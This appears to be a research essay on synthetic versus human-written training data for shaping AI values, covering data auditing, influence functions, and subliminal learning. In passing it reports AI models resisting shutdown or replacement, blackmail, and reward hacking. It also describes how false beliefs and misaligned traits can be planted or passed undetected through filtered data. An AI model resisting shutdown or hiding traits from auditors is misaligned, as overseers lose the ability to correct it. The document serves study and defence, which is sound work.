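Human writing has gaps, and much of it records cruelty, sometimes with the writer's approval. A supporter of selection will answer that this is the reason to select, but selection needs a standard. If the developer writes that standard down, the model's examples of moral knowledge are chosen using written principles, which the argument claims can't capture such knowledge. People can avoid this problem by choosing documents by hand, but only on a small scale. A classifier trained on their choices might extend their judgment to more documents without anyone having to state it, but it could also learn a superficial feature, such as an old-fashioned style.

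Some cruelty in writing is also informative. A reader learns a good deal about tact from a letter complaining that someone lacks it. Removing every unkind document would also remove many of the replies, apologies and reconciliations that follow the unkindness.

A deeper difficulty is that writing is a poor record of conduct. People write letters with care and memoirs to justify themselves, and court records cover the disputes that people couldn't settle themselves. When someone sits in silence with a friend for an hour, usually nobody writes it down. Aristotle held that people become just by doing just acts. His view counts against both synthetic data and selected human writing, because a model doesn't practise tact by reading about it. Reinforcement learning on realistic conversations comes closer to practice, but the grader then needs the judgment that the text was supposed to provide.

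Writers also leave out what they expect readers to know. Few people have written that a guest shouldn't laugh at a funeral. Polanyi's theory suggests that such omissions are common, because people attend to the meaning of a situation and rely on its details without noticing them. But people write these norms down when somebody breaks them, so quarrels, complaints and advice columns are more useful as training data than their tone suggests. Novelists also have to describe details that a guest at the scene would simply see, as in the example of the phone by the sink.

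No amount of text contains the tone of voice or way of walking that Fuchs needed to recognise Gold. This matters less for an assistant whose conversations are also in text. It has to judge someone's mood from the length of a message, an odd change of subject or a joke that falls flat. Real letters and forum threads are full of these signs, but the tidy paragraphs of invented users tend to lack them.

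### Stories and interviews made to order

Developers can generate stories as well as advice, and stories need not state a principle. Kutasov and colleagues' stories reduced misaligned behaviour, so the argument from tacit knowledge can't depend on the difference between principles and narratives.

The argument has to rest on how a story was written. A generator that starts from a principle will choose details that illustrate it, so the story's lesson is one the developer already had. A novelist may start from two people in a kitchen and find out while writing what they owe each other. But plenty of human fiction, from Aesop to Victorian children's tales, also starts with its moral, and a developer could ask a generator to start with a situation and no principle. The story would then draw on the generator's own sense of what people do, which, judging by the story morals, is sound but rather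 uniform.

Another response is to help people state more of what they know. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that the principles in constitutions are too vague to settle particular cases. They define values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding merely practical ones. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might want it to be open and to be quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion counts as a value.

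Researchers had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about what an AI should consider when it answers three divisive questions. One question came from a Christian girl who was thinking about an abortion. The interviews produced criteria such as whether the assistant can help her find people with more life experience to talk to, where a conventional list of values might have "tradition". Participants then judged which of two criteria was wiser for that question, and 89 per cent felt that the process represented them well. They also said the process gave them a clearer idea of what mattered to them.

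These interviews work like Polanyi's motion studies. People who couldn't have listed their values in general could state some of them when given a specific case, so a spec can contain more moral knowledge than its writers could put into it unaided. But an assistant still needs judgment to apply a criterion. "Help her find people with more life experience" is no use to an assistant that can't tell whether she has already asked them. Klingefjord and colleagues also left training a model on these criteria to later work.

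A third option is to pay people to produce the text. *Pay people to create high quality alignment training data* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that AI companies hire scholars and moralists from many traditions to write out how they would reason through hard questions. People with different ethical positions would also play the assistant in long recorded conversations. The post objects to model-written documents because they are less diverse and their style is easy for a model to recognise.

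A scholar who writes out her reasoning records only the knowledge she can state, which may not go far beyond a good constitution. In a long conversation she has to respond to another person, so her tact, her timing and her sense of what to leave unsaid would show in the transcript. Conversation also produces text much faster. The post suggests at least 2 gigabytes of text, which is about 330 million words. Writing that much at 500 words an hour would take about 660,000 hours, while speaking it at 9,000 words an hour would take about 37,000.

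### Whether enough real documents exist

Experiments that train models on selected moral literature are few and small. *StoicLLM* tuned small models on examples from the founding texts of Stoicism. With only 300 examples, the models reflected the inward-facing Stoic virtues strongly, almost as well as models given examples in the prompt. This shows that a model can take up an outlook from a little carefully chosen material. But it is weak evidence about tacit knowledge, because Stoic writers such as Epictetus stated their principles plainly and often, and a developer could have put most of those principles in a spec.

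The larger proposal is to upsample real documents that show people cooperating, keeping their promises or giving up power willingly. Early proposals for shaping a model's values through pretraining data mostly involved documents of this kind. Their advantage over synthetic documents is that the non-fiction describes real events, so the developer isn't giving the model an invented picture of the world. The usual doubt is that too few such documents exist.

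Whether there is enough suitable human writing depends on when in training the developer wants to use it. Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright books, has more than 70,000 titles, or about 7 billion tokens at 100,000 tokens a book. Even if only a tenth were suitable, those 700 million tokens would be twice what Anthropic used when it cut the blackmail rate with synthetic documents late in training. But to make up 1 per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining, or about 59 billion tokens, the developer would have to repeat the suitable books more than 80 times. Web text would help, since mediation reports, the mailing lists of volunteer software projects and the discussion pages behind Wikipedia articles show strangers settling disagreements.

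The doubt is much more justified for cooperation by AI systems. There are now records of agents handing over their work or accepting a correction, but models wrote most of the text in those records.

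## What can be learned by reading the training data

Someone can read either kind of text before the model trains on it. Data is legible if a reader can tell what each document teaches the model. It is auditable if an outsider can check where it came from, what it contains and how it affected the model.

Data can be legible without being auditable, and vice versa. A company might print three synthetic stories about well-behaved AIs in a paper and keep the other 12,000 private. The stories would be legible, but nobody outside the company could audit the dataset. Klingefjord and colleagues point out the opposite problem with human ratings. Outsiders can audit a dataset in which people chose the better of two answers, but will find it hard to see which values each choice reflects. A rater may have preferred an answer because it was more honest, or only because it was shorter. Subliminal learning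 is an extreme case, in which a student model picks up a trait from lists of numbers. Even if a developer published every number, readers would learn nothing about the trait.

Klingefjord and colleagues also want users to be able to trace any answer a model gives to the values behind it, much as readers can trace a court's decision to the earlier cases it cites. In 2024 they judged that even developers who published a constitution were far from this, because a constitution doesn't specify which principle applies to a given answer.

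### How much a person can read

Suppose a person reads 250 words a minute and a token averages 0.75 words. Then:

Hours of reading = tokens × 0.75 / (250 × 60) = tokens / 20,000

At 20,000 tokens an hour, one person would need 150 hours, or about four working weeks, to read the 3 million tokens of advice conversations that lowered Claude Sonnet 4's misalignment rate. Li and colleagues' 41 million tokens of documents on self-preservation would take about 2,000 hours, a full working year. Tice and colleagues trained each of their models on 550 billion tokens, which would take more than 13,000 years of full-time work to read. A small team could read the first dataset and perhaps the second, but not a pretraining corpus.

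Readers can instead take a random sample, which works for common faults. If a share f of the examples has a fault, a reader of n random examples will see it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. In Baines and colleagues' dispatch experiment, 2 per cent of the training examples were enough to overturn most of what the documents had taught. A reader of 150 random examples would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of that 2 per cent. To have the same chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one example out of 100,000, the reader would need a sample of about 300,000.

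The reader also has to recognise the fault. Most answers in the dispatch data only named a crew, so a reader would have to work through the Charter's seven clauses for each one to notice that the crew had been chosen by price instead.

### What a short source makes possible

An authored dataset is developed from a short source, so readers can find out what its developer meant to teach without reading all of it. Slocum and colleagues, for example, implanted the false fact that financial traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. Its source, called a universe context, is six paragraphs long. In it, an economist named Elena Marconi discovers the pattern, and a Swiss hedge fund uses it to improve its predictions by 23 per cent.

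The researchers later asked the trained model whether a master's course in finance should require classes in psychology and neuroscience. The model said it should, citing Marconi's research and the hedge fund's 23 per cent. Anyone who has the six paragraphs can find the source of those reasons within a minute. If the model had picked up the same idea from articles scattered across the web, finding its origin would take much more research.

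A developer who generates training data can also keep the prompts, the name of the generator model and a record of the drafts that reviewers rejected. They can then remove one component of the process, generate the data again and retrain. Kutasov and colleagues did this and found that their final rewriting step produced almost all the benefit of the advice dataset. Removing a component of a pretraining corpus means training a new model from scratch, which is expensive even for a small model.

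An auditor needs the generated text as well as the spec and the prompts, because the generating model adds patterns that neither of them reveals. For example, Google DeepMind's researchers found stock openings in their data only by having models search it.

### Clear documents with unexpected effects

Even a person who has read all the training documents may misjudge what a model will learn from them. Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found that models can miss negations. Slocum and colleagues found that models can also miss warnings. They put a notice at the top of every synthetic document saying that the document was false and that someone had inserted it to mislead language models. In a longer version, they also summarised the false story and identified the untrue parts.

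A human reader would discount a document that carried a notice saying it was false. The models came to believe the false claims about as strongly as they had without the notice, except for the most absurd ones, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They could interpret the notice. When the researchers asked them directly whether the documents were trustworthy, they pointed to it and said the documents were false. Llama 3.3 also rated many of the documents without notices as obviously machine-written, yet it changed its beliefs after training on them.

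One kind of warning did work. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt listed the false facts, said they were false, and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed that prompt, the model didn't believe the facts. They suspect the training changed only a role the model was playing, not its ordinary, truthful character. Putting the same instruction in a document instead of a conversation weakened the beliefs but didn't reliably prevent them. Someone reading both datasets would probably expect the warnings to work equally well.

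These experiments tested facts, and their results may not apply to conduct. If they do, an article explaining that AI systems do not resist being shut down could strengthen a model's association between AI systems and resistance. Jose and Stastny suspected that their reassuring documents about reward hacking had backfired in this way.

Summaries of the data are also a poor guide to its effects. Liu and colleagues found that the similarity of two values' descriptions barely predicts whether training on one will change the other. How wicked a text seems can also be misleading. Training on the villainous web pages that Vetter and colleagues collected often made models incoherent but produced little misalignment.

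### Searching human writing

Selected human text is usually too long to read, but anyone can search it if the developer publishes it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer from one of the Allen Institute's Olmo models with all the text that model trained on. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2, that text is 4.6 trillion tokens long and would take about 230 million hours to read.

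The tool is fast because its makers sorted every position in the corpus in advance, alphabetically by the text that begins there. The tool can then look up a phrase the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary, without scanning the whole corpus. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the ones made of the least likely combinations of words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the conversation. This takes about four and a half seconds for a typical answer.

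In one example, Olmo stated that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The tool found the phrase in training documents, and for most web pages a user can look up the original address and judge whether the source is reliable. In another example, the tool found a line from Olmo's Tolkien-style story in fan fiction about hobbits. The institute has since connected the tool to Olmo 3, as the blogger Simon Willison noted when he tried that model.

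The makers of OLMoTrace warn that a matching document should not be taken as the cause of an answer, or even as evidence for it. The same words may appear in thousands of documents, and the model might have produced them without any of those documents. The tool also misses sources whose wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test in which researchers renamed the variables in code snippets and then searched for the originals. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but for those longer than 15, it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, because each new name broke up the matching text.

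Word matching is a seriously limited way to study dispositions. It can show that a model is repeating something, but a disposition is meant to appear in situations where the model has nothing to repeat. A model that accepts a shutdown notice politely may not share a single unusual phrase with the text that taught it to.

Vetter and colleagues searched web documents by meaning, ranking them by how strongly each one activated the features that could cause misalignment. Some features corresponded to a recognisable subject, but the sarcasm features responded to a mocking tone across many subjects. For some of these, no topic made up more than a tenth of the top documents. A person checking the corpus for harmful subjects would have missed most of these pages.

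As a check, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 top documents for one of its features, and 21 of the 23 features became more active. This shows that the documents can strengthen the features, but not that they created them. The researchers lacked the computing power to test that directly by adding or removing such documents during pretraining. They also used Olmo 3's corpus as a stand-in, because the developers of their four models had not published the training data.

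That last difficulty suggests that much of the argument for human corpora is an argument for publishing training data of either kind. A company's private selection of web pages is no easier to audit than its private synthetic documents, and OLMoTrace searches Olmo's post-training data as readily as its web text. Even when both are published, human writing has one advantage, because outsiders can often look into a web page's address, author and purpose, but can learn a synthetic document's history only from what its developer recorded.

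### Estimating which documents mattered

Influence functions come closer to the question of cause. They estimate how much a model's prediction of some text would change if one example had been missing from its training. In the form that Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested, the influence of a training example z on an output z′ is:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

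L is the model's error in predicting a piece of text, and ∇L is how that error changes as each of the model's weights changes. The score is high when adjusting the weights to predict z better also makes the model predict z′ better. H, the Hessian, corrects for the curvature of the error over the whole training set. It is too large to compute for a language model, so researchers approximate it. The theory also assumes that training has reached a point of lowest error, which rarely happens.

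Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether the method finds the right examples. They removed every sentence from a corpus that contained, for example, a particular grammatical construction or both names in a fact. They then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the reduced corpus. When only the first model gave the correct answer, the removed sentences were probably responsible, and a good method should have ranked them near the top.

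The results varied widely by property. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the construction. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the share was at most 30 per cent, although ordinary keyword search found the right kind of sentence every time. For facts, the highest share was 35 per cent. In the model trained on Wikipedia, one of the more reliable versions of the method mostly picked sentences that mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

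Many of the other examples were still relevant. A sentence about a boy who hurt his knee may well help a model learn when to write "himself". The figures therefore don't show that the method fails, but an auditor still can't assume that a highly ranked document contains the thing the model learned. The best figures came from comparing a correct sentence with an incorrect one that differed only in the property being tested, and an auditor investigating a real answer often has no such pair. All the models were small, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers also chose properties that a model plausibly learns from particular sentences, whereas a disposition to be honest probably depends on much more scattered evidence.

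Influence scores for a single answer also tend to favour text with similar wording. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) instead measured influence on a direction inside the model that represents a trait, such as being evil. They fine-tuned two small models on datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as harmful medical advice. They then ranked the examples by their influence on the trait, removed the highest-ranked ones and trained again. The trait became much weaker in every case, and their method did better than standard influence functions.

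They also tried a simpler method that only measures how strongly each example activates the trait's direction. It often worked about as well as influence functions, and it scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds rather than 1,161. At those rates, scoring the 3.2 billion documents behind Olmo 2 on the same equipment would take nearly 6 years with the simpler method and about 116 years with influence functions. Splitting the work across many machines would shorten this, but for now both methods suit a fine-tuning set much better than a whole pretraining corpus.

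Open corpora let people who did not build a model try to trace its behavior to its training data. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study by Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty. They use influence functions to ask which kinds of document shaped Olmo's social reasoning, including its ability to interpret people's intentions and everyday moral choices. For a disposition, adding up influence scores across many documents of one kind may work better than searching for a single source.

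Outsiders who rely on these estimates also have to trust the choice of method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that one approach may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever one supports their claim. For example, a company might want to blame a scandal on scraped web pages instead of its own synthetic data. The most convincing check is to retrain without the suspected documents, but this can take a lot of computing. It took about 5,700 GPU hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar. Authored data is easier to check this way because a developer usually adds it late in training and can leave part of it out without repeating the earlier training.

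### Examining the model instead of the data

An auditor who can't see the training data may still be able to examine the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes one method. The researchers gave the same 10,000 ordinary web texts to a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the differences in its activations over the first five tokens. They translated these differences into words, and also added them back into the model while it was writing. For a model that had learned the false baking facts, the words included "Culinary". When the differences were added back, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista with something like a baking manual.

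The researchers gave this information to an agent built on GPT-5, which could also send up to five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models but had no access to the training data. Across 33 models, 20 of them trained on synthetic documents, it identified the broad aim of the training 91 per cent of the time. The best agent that could only chat with the models did so 39 per cent of the time, although it had 50 prompts. Both agents had more trouble identifying specific details. The first earned one of the top two grades on a five-point scale for 30 per cent of the models, and the chat-only agent did so for 1 per cent.

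One of the 33 models had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The most prominent word in its activation differences was "cat", and the agent identified the preference without prompting the model. Reading the training data would not have revealed the preference, so in this case the only way to find it was to examine the model.

The method depends on narrow training. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting, in which the model learns to predict one subject everywhere because every training example is about it. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. Mixing unrelated web text into the synthetic documents also removed most of the traces. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged better than a 2, the grade for naming the broad topic and little else. The researchers tested this mixing on three small models,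 and in one, it also weakened the belief they were trying to implant.

Slocum and colleagues trained on equal numbers of synthetic documents and web pages, because without the web pages their models brought up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. Mixing in web pages therefore helps a model behave normally, but it also makes the training harder to detect. An outsider examining such a model would need to read the training documents or test how the model behaves.

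## Traits of developers and generator models that enter the data

A developer who reads all of a training set can still miss something it teaches, such as the preference for cats that a model learned from number sequences. The developer chose much of what is in the data and could defend those choices. Some comes from habits of thought that the people who write the specs and prompts share without noticing. The generator model can also add traits of its own that nobody chose. Asking the people involved usually distinguishes a choice from a habit, because they can give reasons for a choice but are surprised when someone points out a habit. It won't reveal the generator's traits, which they may know as little about as anyone else.

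### Choices that someone could object to

Li and colleagues wrote a spec to stop models from resisting replacement. It draws on Buddhist thought to encourage "equanimity toward the impermanent aspects of the model's own existence". Buddhism teaches that people suffer because they cling to things that can't last, including the self, so the idea suits researchers who want a model to accept being shut down.

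A Christian or Muslim who believes in an immortal soul might object to a widely used assistant taking its attitude to endings from a tradition that denies a permanent self. A Buddhist might dislike a teaching about freedom from suffering being used to make a product easier to switch off. Someone who thinks AI systems may have interests of their own could object that a model trained to be calm about its end would stay calm even if it had good reason to complain.

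The researchers could answer that there is no neutral option, because a model without guidance may fall back on ideas about AIs from science fiction, as Kutasov and colleagues suspect. That is a good answer to someone who wants the developer to leave the subject alone, but not to someone who would have preferred the Stoics, who also taught acceptance of death, or the Book of Ecclesiastes. Li and colleagues compared rules with and without explanations but didn't compare traditions, so their results don't show that the Buddhist passages were needed.

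Kutasov and colleagues made a similar choice when they tried to show good "mental health" in their stories about calm, self-restrained AIs. They hoped the assistant would then behave in new situations as a mentally healthy person would. The AIs' inner monologues describe how they ought to experience a hard conversation.

These stories describe skills, such as setting boundaries and managing self-criticism, in the terms of modern psychotherapy. Other traditions value self-criticism more. In the *Analects*, a disciple of Confucius says that he examines himself every day, and many religious people regard strict self-examination as a duty. People in these traditions might think that an assistant trained on these stories is too easy on itself. The stories also describe an AI's feelings when nobody knows whether a model has any, so they may teach it to report feelings it doesn't have. Kutasov and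 colleagues could test stories about kind AIs without this theme, and drop the theme if the results were as good.

Objectors can learn about both choices because the researchers described them publicly. It would be hard to infer the choices from the models' behaviour. For example, a user who tells an assistant it is about to be replaced and gets a calm reply can't tell whether the calm comes from Buddhism, Stoicism or ordinary politeness.

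### Habits the authors may not notice

The same projects contain assumptions that are easier to overlook. Li and colleagues' spec explains how fear of termination can undermine good judgment, which presupposes that a model could be afraid. Documents based on it may teach a model to handle the fear well, but they also link AI systems with fear. Likewise, a story in which an AI manages its self-criticism also depicts an AI that criticises itself. Such reassurance can backfire, as Jose and Stastny suspected their documents about reward hacking did, but nobody has reported measuring whether it did in these projects.

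The documents in *Alignment midtraining for animals* consistently showed concern for animals leading to better results, such as greater efficiency or more innovation. A model could learn from them that kindness brings practical benefits, and have little guidance for cases where it doesn't. The researchers knew about this pattern and defended it in a footnote, but another team could reuse their template without considering it.

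Google DeepMind's automated search for stock phrases would probably be worse at finding an assumption that every document shares, because there would be no documents without it for comparison. A reader from a different background is more likely to notice such an assumption. For example, someone who doubts that models have inner lives would immediately question the monologues.

### A preference that passes through numbers

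Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues first reported subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in 2026.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loved owls, or another animal, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out every answer that contained anything except properly formatted numbers, which was between 23 and 38 per cent of the answers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the prompt about owls. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named the owl more often than before. For comparison, they trained a control student on numbers from a teacher that had no such prompt.

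The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, and when the trait was misalignment instead of a favourite animal. It appeared mainly when teacher and student were the same model. According to Nature Asia, a site run by the journal's publisher, the researchers acknowledge that most of the traits they tested were simple and that nobody yet knows how more complex ones would pass from teacher to student.

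Filtering doesn't prevent this, because the numbers never mention owls. In a later replication with a teacher model that had a preference for pandas, researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish its numbers from ordinary ones. The classifier scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Why the student moves towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the result. Suppose that teacher and student start with identical weights, and that training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Whatever gave the teacher its trait is part of d. For any set of inputs, let J be the table that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. In the simplest case, the student takes one small training step, of size η, that reduces the squared difference between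 the two sets of outputs. Its weights move by:

s = η JᵀJd

The product of the student's movement and the teacher's shows whether they point the same way:

s · d = η (Jd) · (Jd) ≥ 0

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, whatever the inputs. The student may move towards the teacher only slightly, but it can't move away. In Cloud and colleagues' general version, a small enough imitation step on any data can't take the student further from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's training objective. The argument would fail if the student had started from different weights, because its outputs would then differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to the trait.

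The theorem covers only one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about a full training run once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens over many steps with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that meant nothing. They trained a teacher on the digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

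The student was trained without any digits or labels, yet on average it recognised 55 per cent of test digits, where guessing would give about 10. On 78 per cent of training steps, the student's update pointed towards the teacher's skill, but only very weakly. The alignment averaged 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means that two directions are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from each step, the student matched the three outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10 per cent. A milder remedy, which kept the student close to its starting point early in training, lowered accuracy only to 49 per cent.

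The theorem also doesn't directly cover most of the language-model experiments, because the teacher in those usually gets its trait from a prompt, which doesn't change its weights.

### A hidden direction, or a side effect of cheap training

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that covers prompted teachers. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour towards a trait. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much as a single steering vector would. Because the vector changes everything the teacher computes, it also slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates. A student that learns to predict those numbers learns a similar vector, which makes it express a preference for cats too.

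Their interventions support this. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student learned almost nothing about cats. Undoing the change along the student's own vector removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. As the account predicts, students generally picked up preferences for the animals that the vector could make the untrained model prefer (correlation 0.75 across 16 animals). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect on the untrained model, and students didn't acquire the preference. Different models represent the same trait by different directions with different side effects, which would explain why a model learns so little from numbers written by a different model.

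In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute subliminal learning to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on instead. The size of the add-on, called its rank, limits how complicated a change the model can learn. They found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks, weak at very low and very high ones, and absent when they trained all the weights.

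The effect also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student model trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in about 50 per cent of its answers when given the same system prompt as in training. With an empty system prompt, it did so in 13 per cent, close to the original model's 9 per cent. The researchers conclude that the effect is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably.

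Blank and colleagues also saw the effect only with low-rank training, so the two groups mostly agree on the facts. They disagree about whether the effect is an accident of that method or whether low-rank training is part of how it works. The word "artefact" seems too strong, because Kitkana and Arora's digit network had no LoRA add-on and its student still learned the teacher's skill. Cloud and colleagues had also found the strongest and most consistent effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which doesn't disclose its method and which Nief and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't study. Nief and colleagues' results are still somewhat reassuring for a developer who trains all of a model's weights on synthetic documents, but less so for the many smaller teams that use LoRA, including the animal-compassion researchers.

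### What happened when others repeated it

The strength of the effect varies across open models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the animal experiment and confirmed its main finding. It also tested preferences for actors and politicians, and added a task in which the teacher continued chess openings. Qwen2.5 showed a large effect, Gemma 3 a smaller one and Ministral almost none. Chess moves transmitted preferences less strongly than numbers did.

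Preferences for politicians transferred from teacher to student more strongly than preferences for animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, the Qwen student named him in about 78 per cent of answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. The student also became less likely to refuse questions about politicians, although the teacher's prompt had only named a favourite. Students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did.

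A student may also acquire a trait related to its teacher's instead of the same trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on the output of teachers that favoured particular colours, animals or cities, and measured how much more likely each possible answer became. A teacher that liked emerald could raise the student's probability of saying "green" by more than its probability of saying "emerald". In 75 per cent of 900 cases across five open models, the answer that gained most was not the teacher's favourite, though it was usually similar. A developer who checks a student only for the teacher's known faults could therefore miss a related one.

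Traits can also persist when each model writes the data for the next. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model to prefer owls and had it generate numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers, another fresh copy on the second model's numbers, and so on for ten generations. The first model mentioned owls in every test answer. Averaged over three chains, the rate fell to 56 per cent in the next generation and to 21 per cent by the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

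With an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls either, but their activations still pointed partly in the owl direction, so a test of behaviour alone would have missed the trait. When the researchers took the difference in activations between one of these models and the original model and added it to the original's activations, the original began to mention owls even without the system prompt. These figures describe favourable cases, because the researchers chose two of the three chains knowing that almost all of the first model's output would pass the filter. In another chain, the first model mostly answered with words instead of numbers, so few answers passed and the trait died out.

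### When a developer should worry

The condition that teacher and student share a base model is often met in ordinary development, because companies use their own models to generate data. Anthropic generated the advice conversations for Claude Sonnet 4 this way. An unmodified model can't pass itself a trait it lacks, but this generator was following a hidden instruction, like the teachers in the animal experiments, and parts of that instruction could pass to the student without showing in the text. The risk is greater if the generator has picked up a fault in its own post-training, such as a habit of cheating on tests, and then writes data for a new model built on the same base.

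Generating data with another company's model may not prevent the generator's traits from passing to the trained model. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, cite recent work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. A developer's documents and conversations usually cover many subjects, whereas number sequences cover almost none, so the number experiments are a poor guide to how safe it is to switch generators.

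Hu and colleagues also describe a way to look for such traits before training. If a hidden prompt shaped a dataset, no other prompt should make the original model predict that dataset as well. Their method searches for the best-fitting prompt and has the model put it into words. For numbers written by teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, it named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 7 for the best rival method. It sometimes found the trait in data that hadn't changed the student. The researchers then changed how they trained the student and produced the effect in models that had seemed immune, so Ministral's resistance may depend partly on the training method. The search method is easiest to apply when the auditor has the generator, and it has mostly been tested on simple traits that came from a prompt.

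Hu and colleagues also found hidden preferences in subsets of existing preference data that a model had selected for agreement with a prompt. A developer who uses a model to select human writing might therefore pass on some of that model's traits, though these experiments don't show that this happens by accident.

### Three generators with the same instructions

Generators also differ in ways unrelated to hidden signals. The animal-compassion researchers gave one template to three models and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 on 1,000 documents from each. Before this training, Llama scored about 10 per cent on their test of compassion towards animals.

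| Generator | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 46.7% |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.4% |
| xAI's Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% |

The researchers suggest that Gemini did best because Google trained it to follow instructions on many kinds of task, while the others are more specialised for reasoning or speed. This is speculative, and Google also offers Flash-Lite mainly as a fast, cheap model. A simpler explanation is that the team probably refined the template by looking at output from Gemini, their default generator. Another is that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also graded the test and may have favoured answers that resembled its own writing. The researchers report the gaps as highly significant, but they trained only one model per generator, so the gaps may partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

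Even so, a gap of 8 or 9 points is nearly as large as the 11 points that separated the animal-trained model from its control in another of their experiments. A developer who publishes the template but not the generator's name leaves out a detail that may matter about as much as the template.

*Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI weigh values differently. The researchers generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between principles in model specs. They also found thousands of cases where the specs contained contradictions or allowed more than one reading. In such cases, a generator that works from a spec has to choose by its own priorities, and it will probably make the same choice in thousands of documents.

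### Whose writing fills the web

Human text comes from many writers, not one generator model, but the people who write online aren't a representative sample of humanity. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) report in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* that more than 93 per cent of GPT-3's training data was in English. In 2020 and 2021, about 98 per cent of people in Northern Europe used the internet, compared with 29 per cent in Africa. Literacy, income, disability and secure housing also affect who writes online.

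Between June and October 2021, the researchers had a version of GPT-3 with very little post-training summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures. The summaries often replaced a text's values with others. One described Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, another turned a humanitarian appeal by the German chancellor Angela Merkel into an argument for controlling immigration, and a third turned a feminist passage by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice based on gender stereotypes. Summaries of United Nations and UNESCO documents preserved the original values better, which the researchers attribute to wording that many countries had negotiated.

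The study is exploratory, and nobody can repeat it because the original model is gone. GPT-3 was also a much weaker summariser than current models, and some of the changes in its summaries may have been mistakes. But random mistakes would not so often point towards one country's political arguments. The model seems to have filled gaps in its understanding with the views most common in its training data.

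The skew can be political, but it can also be subtler. Johnson and colleagues contrast the American saying "the squeaky wheel gets the grease" with the Japanese saying "the nail that sticks out gets hammered down." A model trained on text where the first is far more common may come to treat speaking up for oneself as common sense. Kutasov and colleagues' healthy AI, which sets boundaries, would fit that assumption, and its designers may share it.

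### One author or many

To compare the two kinds of skew, suppose that each document leans in some direction on a question, and split that lean into a part b that all the documents share and a part eᵢ that is peculiar to document i. The average lean of n documents is:

b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

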